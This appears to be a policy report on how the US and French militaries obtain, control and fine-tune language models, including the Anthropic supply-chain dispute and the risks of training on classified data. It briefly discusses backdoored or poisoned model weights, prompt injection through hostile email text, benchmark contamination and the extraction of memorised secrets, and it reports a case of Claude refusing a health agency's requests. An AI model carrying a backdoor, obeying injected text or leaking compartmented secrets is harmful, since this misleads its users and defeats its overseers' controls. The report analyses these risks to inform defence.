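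The department would also have to keep spending to stay current. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the department took two years to match today's best model, the cost of a leading training run would grow almost sixfold in that time on the trend that Cottier and colleagues found. The department would have to compete for engineers with the companies it was trying to catch.

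### CamoGPT

The American services built the software for their first chatbots around other people's models, although the chatbots' names suggest that the military built its own versions of ChatGPT.

The Army's AI Integration Center started work on CamoGPT in the autumn of 2023 and released it the following spring. By August 2025, according to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*, it had 75,000 users and could handle both unclassified and classified information. The team had three service members and five contractors. Aidan Doyle, one of its data engineers, told Comanse that "our team does not train LLMs" (large language models) and that the team hosted published models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral.

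A team of eight was able to build CamoGPT, an Army chatbot, by using models that companies had trained. The Army could run it on its own networks and keep the weights, but any backdoor planted during training would have remained in the weights.

Doyle's team hoped to develop a model specifically for the Army that would understand its acronyms and base its advice on Army doctrine. The team also wanted CamoGPT to become an established acquisition programme. Instead, the Army returned it to research use after introducing a service-wide replacement, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* reports that by January 2026 the workspace gave staff access to more than 23 models made by industry, while CamoGPT was used to test AI agents. The workspace runs on software from the company Ask Sage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

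### NIPRGPT

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT in June 2024 and named it after the military's unclassified network, NIPRNet. It initially ran open-weight models on computers the laboratory controlled. Nordot reported at the time that the laboratory was not training a model or using users' questions to improve one.

The models may have changed later. In December 2025 an Air Force spokesperson described NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated with the laboratory's help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* refers to customised versions of public models, reportedly including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the companies do not publish. These accounts can all be true if the Air Force began with open-weight models and added commercial ones. None describes a model the Air Force trained from scratch.

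NIPRGPT could also use documents that users uploaded, through a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When someone asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant passages in the documents and adds them to the question. The model then generates an answer from both. It can use a new document immediately because its weights don't need to be retrained.

More than 700,000 people across the department used NIPRGPT, but it was hard to host. In DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, said that "the compute is not there", either in the Air Force's own centres or at its commercial suppliers. There were too few computers to run finished models, even before anyone had tried to train one.

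In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over concerns about cybersecurity and data handling. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), released three months later, lists independent security assessments and extensive tests by a certified red team. Government ownership evidently did not settle security concerns, even between two services of the same department. Some AI companies also complained that the Air Force was spending time and money on something they already sold.

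The laboratory had intended NIPRGPT to be temporary. At the launch, its chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, called the tool a "critical bridge" while larger commercial tools went through security approval, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*. Bullock hoped those tools would "vastly surpass" it.

The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025, three weeks after the department launched a commercial replacement. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported shortly before the closure that staff would lose their chat histories and would have to move any important files themselves, because the Air Force had provided no export tool. A government owner can withdraw a service at short notice, a risk people usually associate with vendors.

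### VICTOR and the "model armory"

VICTOR, the Army's newer project, combines a discussion forum for soldiers with a chatbot called VictorBot. News reports in April 2026 made VictorBot sound like a model the Army had trained itself. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) reports that the model "is trained on internal information" from the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran. International Business Times UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops* refers to training on classified data.

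The Army describes VICTOR as something closer to a search tool. Its *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) says the platform connects existing collections of doctrine and lessons from past operations, so that soldiers get one "synthesized" answer instead of searching each collection. Paul Reese, an official at the Army's Combined Arms Center, said at a conference in August that VICTOR was still a prototype and that the Army was only that week starting to load material from more than 1,600 databases, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026).

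If the Army began loading the records in August, most of them could not have shaped VictorBot's weights in April. Some training probably does take place, since International Business Times UK also reports, citing a WIRED interview with the Army's chief technology officer, that an unnamed vendor runs and fine-tunes the models. VICTOR is therefore best understood as a search tool over Army records with a vendor's language model on top.

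Retrieval is probably a better design for this purpose than training a model on everything. If a lesson from Ukraine turns out to be wrong, the Army can delete the document and VictorBot will stop finding it, whereas a model trained on it would need retraining. The software can also hide a classified report from soldiers who are not cleared to read it, which is hard to do once the report's contents are in a model's weights. But an attacker who got into a soldier's forum account could post false advice, and the chatbot might repeat it even though no one had changed the model.

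A first group of soldiers and civilians was testing VICTOR in August 2026, and the Army planned to start releasing it more widely in October.

The Army is also working on a "model armory" under Project ARIA, which it launched in March 2026 to put AI to use quickly. Soldiers would describe what they need, and the system would deliver a suitable AI tool that works even where the enemy has cut communications. In the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026), officials said they were working with top AI companies but did not name them or say who would train the models. A model that works without a connection has to run on the soldier's own equipment, so the Army would need at least copies of the weights. The Army has reported no users or results so far.

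### France's AMIAD

France has gone further towards owning the whole pipeline. In May 2024 its armed forces ministry set up AMIAD, a defence AI agency that answers directly to the minister. The agency had about 100 engineers by October 2024 and planned to recruit 300 people by the end of 2026, according to AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026).

France also has its own computing power. In 2024 its armed forces ministry ordered what it called Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer for AI, to train models and adapt them to military tasks (Ministère des Armées, 2024). The machine, at Suresnes near Paris, has no internet connection, and French citizens with security clearances maintain it. Even so, France bought it from a partnership between Orange, a French company, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American one.

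The ministry opened the Asgard supercomputer in September 2025. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* lists likely uses such as recognising targets in thermal and radar images, identifying radio emitters and detecting drones. Most of these uses involve narrow models that learn from secret recordings, the kind of work for which an in-house computer makes the most sense. Defence companies can also use Asgard, so their engineers can work on such recordings without taking them away.

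For general language models, France has turned to Mistral AI, a French company. Its armed forces ministry signed a three-year framework agreement with Mistral in December 2025, which AMIAD oversees, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that Mistral will fine-tune its models on defence data and run them on French infrastructure. Thierry's *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (2026) describes uses ranging from drafting arms contracts to planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon.

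So even a country that highly values independence and owns a large supercomputer does not rely on its own staff to train a general model. It can rely on a suitable national supplier instead, an option few other countries have.

A military that avoids depending on foreign suppliers may also have to wait longer for its AI tools. In September 2026, France presented Arcadia, its planned AI command software, as an answer to Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that American forces already use. Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, reports that Arcadia will not enter service before the end of 2027.

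### GenAI.mil and the official's four hours

On 9 December 2025, the Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, which replaced NIPRGPT. It gives military staff access to commercial models, starting with a government version of Google's Gemini. It has since added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. By 2 July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of the about three million people the department wanted to reach, and more than twice as many as NIPRGPT attracted in 18 months.

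These numbers show how quickly a department can distribute commercial models, but they are weak evidence that the models are better. The Air Force told NIPRGPT's users to move to GenAI.mil or another approved system, and later made GenAI.mil its standard platform, MeriTalk reports. Some managers also push their staff to use AI. One official told Vincent that nobody on the team may bring in a product without running it "through AI at least once". A user count treats someone who tried the tool in January the same as someone who relies on it every day.

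Another official was less happy, and told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude, which the official pays for at home, could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and the official blamed restricted access rather than the quality of the models. GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other programs to its models, and the official could not build agents or use the tool inside an email inbox. Others may have had more freedom, since a GenAI.mil team had trained sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July.

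A model the military built itself would not solve this problem, because it would run on the same networks, probably with the same restrictions. In 2020, long before the department had any chatbots to restrict, Perkins complained that uniformed engineers could build side projects much more easily on their personal computers than on government equipment.

Some of the restrictions also have good reasons, since hostile text in an email could misdirect an assistant with access to the inbox. The department could probably recover much of the lost time by allowing such tools for low-risk work first, though probably not all of it.

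### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Instead of renting a commercial model or training one from scratch, a military can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. This would suit Doyle's hope for a chatbot that knows the Army's acronyms. In the first row of the table above, fine-tuning with three passes over 10,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each would take nine chip-hours. Engineers would repeat the run many times with different settings, but even a hundred runs would cost less than $2,000 in computing.

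The training examples cost more. If an experienced soldier took ten minutes to write or check each one, 10,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year's work. Testing would add to that. The military would then have to run the model for all its users, and the Air Force ran short of computers when it did this.

In return, the military would have a model that no company can withdraw. Fine-tuning works well for teaching a model vocabulary, formats and habits, such as how to lay out an order. It is less reliable for teaching facts that change, which the military could supply through retrieval, as VICTOR does. It also cannot turn a mediocre base model into a leading one, so the choice of base model matters a great deal.

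That choice is awkward for the United States and its allies, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A military could run one on an isolated network to keep it from sending anything back to China. Isolation would not remove a backdoor, though, and no scanner can reliably rule one out. The US Air Force said in 2025 that NIPRGPT had never loaded models from "nation state actor" sources. It did not define the term, but a military that excludes such sources would be unlikely to accept a Chinese model.

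American companies are trying to offer alternatives. Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better than Ergo on two coding tests. The department's other possible suppliers include NVIDIA, which publishes open-weight models, and Reflection, a start-up that set out to build them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing* lists both among eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks.

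Ergo succeeded on 65% of tasks and the stronger model on 85%, so Ergo failed more than twice as often. How much that matters depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. Suppose the stronger model costs $1 a task and Ergo costs 10 cents. A military could give Ergo 100 tasks for $10, then pay $35 to have the stronger model redo the 35 that failed. It would spend $45 instead of $100 and should finish at least as many tasks.

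This works for code because a program can run automatic tests and find most of the failures at once. No such test exists for an intelligence summary, so an analyst would have to check each one against the original reports, and a weaker model would leave more mistakes to find. The cost of the analyst's time would soon cancel out the savings on computing, and the harm from any missed mistakes could far outweigh them.

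## Who controls a commercial model once the military depends on it?

When a military buys a commercial model, the company that made it keeps some control. It may forbid certain uses, change how the next version behaves, or stop supplying the model. A vendor can do all of this openly, under a contract both sides signed, so scanners and hashes meant to catch tampering would not detect it. But if a headquarters plans its operations with a model, losing that model halfway through a campaign would disrupt its planning.

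A vendor can restrict the use of its model by contract, but that works only if the customer obeys. A restriction built into the product through training or a filter takes effect whether or not the customer agrees. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude it was using refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

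### Control under the five arrangements

The five ways of obtaining a model leave the vendor with different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | What the vendor can still do | What the government can do if the vendor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Renting access | Change, restrict or withdraw the model, within the contract | Find another vendor |
| A vendor's model on a military network | Withhold new versions and end the licence | Run the existing copy while the licence lasts |
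| Licensed weights | Withhold new versions and set limits on use | Run the copy, and retrain it if the licence allows |
| An open-weight model | Withhold new versions and set conditions in the public licence | Run and retrain its copy |
| A model built from scratch | Nothing, though contractors may have rights in some data or code | Carry on, if it has the staff |

Even open weights can come with conditions. Meta's rules for its Llama models prohibited military use, and the company had to make an exception for US national security agencies in November 2024.

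A vendor's legal rights may also give it little control once the military has a copy of its model. Under US law, a company can usually claim money if the government uses its software without permission, but it can't get a court to stop the use. Without remote access, the vendor can't switch the model off either. The government still depends on the vendor for new versions, however, because a model that isn't updated soon falls behind rival models and changing conditions on the battlefield.

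### Data rights

The Department of Defense has long-standing rules on data rights, which are its rights to use software and technical data from contractors. The contractor normally keeps ownership, and the government gets a licence whose scope depends mainly on who paid for the development.

If the government paid for all of the software's development, it gets "unlimited rights" and can use the software, change it and give it to anyone. If the government and the contractor both paid, the government normally gets "government purpose rights". It can then use and change the software for any government activity and give it to other contractors for government work, but it can't let them sell the software commercially. These rights usually become unlimited after five years. If the contractor paid for everything, the government gets much narrower rights, mostly for its own internal use.

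For commercial software, by contrast, the department generally accepts the licence that other customers get, unless it negotiates different terms or the licence conflicts with federal law. Leading language models are commercial products, so a vendor's usage policy can become part of the contract. If the department had government purpose rights in a model instead, the vendor would have no basis for banning particular government uses.

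It is less clear how these rules apply to weights trained on government data. Officials wrote the rules for computer programs and documents, and weights don't fit neatly into either category. Supplying the data doesn't by itself give the government rights in the weights, because those rights usually depend on who paid for the development.

Suppose a company fine-tunes its own vehicle detector on the Army's drone footage, at the Army's expense. Under the rules, the Army's rights depend on who funded each separable part of the software. But fine-tuning can change numbers throughout the model, so nobody can point to the part the Army paid for. The Army could argue that the whole model had mixed funding, which would give the Army government purpose rights. The company could reply that it had sold a commercial product with minor changes.

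Rights would be easier to divide if the training produced a small add-on and left the main weights unchanged. The Army could claim unlimited rights in the add-on if it had paid for all the work, but it would still need the company's permission to run the base model. A court might read the rules differently, so the Army would do better to settle the matter in the contract. The contract should also require the company to deliver the weights, because the Army cannot exercise a right to copy weights it has never received.

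### Anthropic's two conditions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance with these restrictions in place.

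Anthropic had no technical way of enforcing the conditions. It couldn't see the department's prompts or how the department was using the model.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department demanded the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a concern that a promise to stay within the law would not have met.

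The department objected to giving a supplier any veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the conditions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations.

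The department became more suspicious when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised the question of whether the company would disable its software. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

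### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since a supply-chain risk designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while compelling Anthropic to provide it implied that the department needed it.

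Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that it had no statutory basis for this wider ban.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

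Anthropic's lawyer later argued that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The department replied that cancelling its own contracts would not address the use of Claude in other contractors' products. This is a real difficulty, since an army may depend on a model it never bought directly. But Rita Lin, the federal judge in California, noted that ordinary procurement rules also provide ways to handle risky subcontractors, and that the department had not explained why they were inadequate.

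### The August and September rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws have different review procedures. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation under the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. She held that the law is aimed at covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

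Much of her ruling depended on what Anthropic could technically do. The company submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Nobody in the case rebutted this. To change Claude, Anthropic had to train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use.

The government's account of the danger changed several times. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but he dropped that claim in a second declaration a week later. In May a Justice Department lawyer still told the appeals court in Washington that Anthropic was technically able to prevent the military from using its AI, Law & Crime reports. In the California case, the government said it was concerned about a "poisoned" update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and based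 its case on a lack of trust in the company.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law that defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, to include "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

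Anthropic has no remote off switch for Claude, but the majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use models that stay "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

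Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, the next vendor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Both rulings can stand, since they concern different laws. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the judges disagreed about why the department acted. Lin gave weight to Hegseth's and Trump's public attacks on the company and to Michael's email the day after the designation. The majority thought the refused contract term was a sufficient explanation.

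The majority was right that a vendor keeps influence through its updates, and Lin perhaps put too much faith in the department's tests, which could miss a backdoor. But every vendor poses the same risk, including those that accept "all lawful uses". The government itself argued that Anthropic could secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed, so the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted those terms.

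The department's better argument is that a company that openly opposes certain uses is more likely to train its next model to refuse them. But testers could catch that fairly easily by giving the new version the relevant tasks before it replaces the old one. If it refused, the department would still have to find a substitute, but it would not discover the problem during a battle.

### After the September ruling

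On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

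As of 20 November, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear Anthropic's case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

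### Using several vendors

Michael's answer to dependence is for the department to use several companies' models. Michael said it would have been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model" even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reports. Work on the Maven Smart System, the command software that Palantir supplies, had moved months earlier. Michael said its users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

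If those figures are right, the department showed that it can replace a leading model. But the switch took more than six months and missed the original 180-day deadline, even though Anthropic had offered to help. A vendor that went bankrupt or lost its data centres in a war might give no notice. To switch in hours, the department would need to have a second model already approved for the same network and tested on the same tasks, and keep paying for both.

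Using several vendors also doesn't help if they all impose the same condition. The department could replace Anthropic because other companies were willing to accept broader terms. If all of them had refused to support autonomous weapons, four contracts would have been no better than one. Even with a choice of models, the department can still depend on the company that owns the software around them.

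### Rebuilding the government's own capacity

The military depends on Palantir in this second way. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. The system combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web with AI tools that recommend targets. These tools include language models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

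Under the data rights rules, a contractor can own software that the government paid for, so ownership alone doesn't determine what the military may do with it. The department might have broad rights to the parts developed with public money and only a commercial licence for the parts Palantir had already built. Even if the department had broad rights, another company couldn't take over without the source code, the data formats and people who understood them.

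Amos Toh and Margaret Mullins trace the government's limited control over military AI to decades of outsourcing. (Toh also co-wrote the Brennan Center's report on military AI.) The government expected competition to make technology cheaper and better. Instead, they argue, the defence industry consolidated after the Cold War, costs did not fall, and the government lost much of its ability to build and maintain systems itself. Because it mostly rents AI, it has little power to examine or control the models and data that guide decisions about whom to attack.

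They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the systems that hold and process data. They would still let it buy commercial technology, and they accept that building expertise would be expensive and inefficient at first.

If the government owned the data systems and their connections to the models, it could replace a model without asking Palantir to do the work, and it could also replace Palantir. This would not have prevented the argument with Anthropic, because the department would still have wanted a leading language model, which would be very expensive to build.

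Toh and Mullins doubt that the department has found an adequate substitute for Claude. Their article came out in October, but the press reports it links to about the difficulty of removing Claude are from March. Michael's figures are newer, but nobody outside the department appears to have checked them, and Michael also wrote the risk assessment behind Anthropic's designation.

A smaller version of their proposal might bring much of the benefit. Besides holding its own data and test sets, the department could record everywhere it uses each model and require standard connections that any vendor can support. It would need a team of engineers for this, but it would not have to train a leading model.

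### Vendor conditions as a check

Some people see a vendor's conditions as a safeguard against misuse. Anthropic argued that it based its conditions on its knowledge of how its models fail. A company that has tested a model for months may know about weaknesses that an eager customer overlooks. It can also object in public, whereas an engineer inside a classified government programme may have nobody to tell. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that punishing Anthropic would chill debate among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse".

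The opposing case is about who should decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a military can't plan reliably if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic's executives are also unelected, and people who like the company's two conditions might not support a vendor that refused to let its model help defend a particular ally.

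The case suggests that such a check is weak. After Anthropic refused, the department could still pursue both uses through other vendors. Similarly, Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and, according to Toh and Mullins, Palantir took over the contract. While Anthropic's conditions were in force, the company depended on the department to obey them because it could not see what the department was doing.

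The refusal made the disagreement public, and without it people would have learned much less about what the department wanted to be free to do with AI. If the department trained and owned all its models, no vendor could alert the public in this way, and it would be harder for outsiders to know when to ask questions.

Congress could write the limits into law instead. A ban on a particular kind of surveillance would apply both to models the department rented and to ones it built itself, and would still apply if the department changed suppliers. It would also give elected representatives the decision that Hegseth did not want to leave to a company. But to enforce the ban, Congress or an independent inspector would have to see how the department used the models, which Anthropic could never do.

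## Can companies train their models inside a government environment?

A military that can't build a leading model and doesn't want to send secret data to a vendor can ask the vendor for a finished base model, then provide the data and a secure government site for training it further. Young Bang's plan for Project Linchpin was similar, except that Bang expected the Army to do the extra training itself. A vendor that guards its weights closely would probably want its own engineers involved.

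### The plan for classified data

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Department of Defense was discussing letting companies train their language models inside a government environment. Some companies' models were already answering questions about classified material, including targets in Iran. A model retains nothing from answering questions about a document once the software clears the text, because its weights don't change, but training on the document changes the weights and could permanently store parts of the text in them.

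The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes the proposal to copy a company's model into a data centre accredited for classified work and train it there on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

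These details came from one unnamed defence official. Engineers can start a training run without reading the data, but it is hard to work out why a model has learned something wrong without looking at the examples, so "rare" access might become routine. It is unclear whether the company could take the new weights away or who would have rights in them, since owning the data would not settle that.

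It is also unclear whether any of this training has begun. The department's later announcements concern running models on its networks, which is a smaller step than training them. In May it announced agreements to put several companies' models on classified networks (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Contract records suggest that AI companies do more than sell finished models to the military. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis. Under a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI places engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The records don't show that a company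 has trained a model on classified information, because the government redacted much of the text and "refinement" could mean anything from rewriting a model's instructions to retraining it.

The agreements also let the department give the companies benchmark datasets, which are sets of test tasks with known answers. A company could use them to improve its model for military work. But it might also train on them, deliberately or by accident, and its model would score well without being better at the job. The department would need a second set of tests that none of the companies had seen.

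### What is military about ChatGPT Mil?

On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil. Officials have mostly described changes to the computers and software around the ChatGPT Mil model, though the department's description of it as "tailored to warfighter needs" could suggest that OpenAI had trained it on military records.

A defence official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that engineers built ChatGPT Mil in a separate environment because sensitive documents can't go on a commercial model. Work began in February. A former official said that preparing any leading model for GenAI.mil involves finding enough computers and keeping track of each user's security conditions. While one defence agency builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

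ChatGPT Mil appears to use one of OpenAI's ordinary models. According to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, it started with GPT-5.4 Terra, which OpenAI planned to replace soon with GPT-5.6 Terra. Staff can set up custom versions of ChatGPT Mil for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms, and Grok for Government offers reusable "playbooks" that record how an office does things. Features like these can work by giving the model saved instructions and documents, without retraining it. Both products are approved only for unclassified work.

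OpenAI has promised not to train its models on the department's data, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports a narrower promise, that the data will not train OpenAI's "public or commercial models". The narrower wording would allow a separate, military-only model that learns from the data, although neither account mentions one.

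A company can also change how a model behaves without using any military data. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document calling for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft by the department and that the final agreement omits the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if it was a draft, it shows the department wanted a model that would refuse fewer requests.

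### How a model can reveal a secret

Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and people can see only the ones they need for their work. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not read reports from secret agents about Chinese military technology.

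Suppose engineers fine-tune one model on reports from both compartments. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next word in each report more likely. The model can get better at predicting ordinary sentences by learning general patterns of language. But an agent's name follows no general pattern, so the model can predict it better only by storing something specific to the report it appears in. After training, the weights contain traces of both compartments, with no record of which report affected which weight.

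Later, the Iraq analyst types a question that happens to resemble the opening of one of the Chinese reports, and the model continues with the agent's name. The controls on the original file don't help, because the model never opens the file. Training the model to refuse questions about China would make this less likely, but the name would still be in the weights, and a differently worded question might bring it out.

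Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports a similar warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. Mehta was concerned that a model shared across the whole department could give people information they weren't cleared to see. The information would stay inside the department, but agencies compartmentalize information partly to limit how much any one disloyal employee can give away.

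Microsoft's backdoor scanner works by getting a corrupted model to reproduce some of the text used to corrupt it, which shows that models memorise fine-tuning examples. Those examples share a trigger, though, so a report the model saw only once would probably be harder to recover.

The department could measure the risk during its unclassified trial. Engineers could add the names of 1,000 invented agents to the training text and have testers try to extract them from the model. If the testers extracted none, they could be 95% confident that the same kind of questioning would reveal fewer than about 0.3% of similar names. A trial that used only satellite images would not measure this risk.

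### A version for each compartment

One remedy is to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each compartment. The Iraq analyst's copy cannot repeat a Chinese report it was not trained on. This protection works however much a model memorises, as long as staff file every report in the right compartment and give each user the right copy.

Many people are cleared for several compartments, so a separate copy of the model might be needed for each combination. Ten compartments can be combined in 1,023 ways. A small fine-tuning run uses less than $20 of computing, so training a copy for every combination would cost about $20,000. But if one person needed a working day to test each copy, the testing would take more than four years. Many combinations would have no users, which would reduce the work.

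Engineers could instead train ten small add-ons and load only those that match a user's clearances. They would still have to test the add-ons together, because two that work well separately may interfere with each other. They would also have to guard each add-on as closely as the reports it was trained on, because a thief could spend unlimited time querying it for information from those reports.

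### Leaving the secrets in a library

Retrieval, the method behind the Army's VICTOR, avoids training on secrets. The software searches only the reports a user is cleared to read. According to German, such systems often erase the questions and answers at the end of a session.

The protection depends on accurate labels. If staff mislabel one report in 10,000, a library of a million reports will have 100 in the wrong place, though staff can fix each mistake by correcting the label.

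A model given only a few passages at a time can also miss a pattern spread across hundreds of reports. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." But a model with too little information can't do its job.

Retrieval is already widespread in government. Ask Sage, which sells a retrieval system, had 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 US agencies in April 2026. This adoption isn't evidence that the systems are secure. Much of German's account comes from people who have built or sold them, and it gives no figures for how often a system shows someone a passage they shouldn't see.

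### Limiting what the model memorises

The third remedy changes the training so that no single report can affect the weights very much. The best-known method, differential privacy, limits each example's influence on every adjustment and adds random noise. In its simplest form, it guarantees that

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of reports that differ by one report, and $M(D)$ is the model that results from training on $D$. $S$ is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reveal a certain name. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee.

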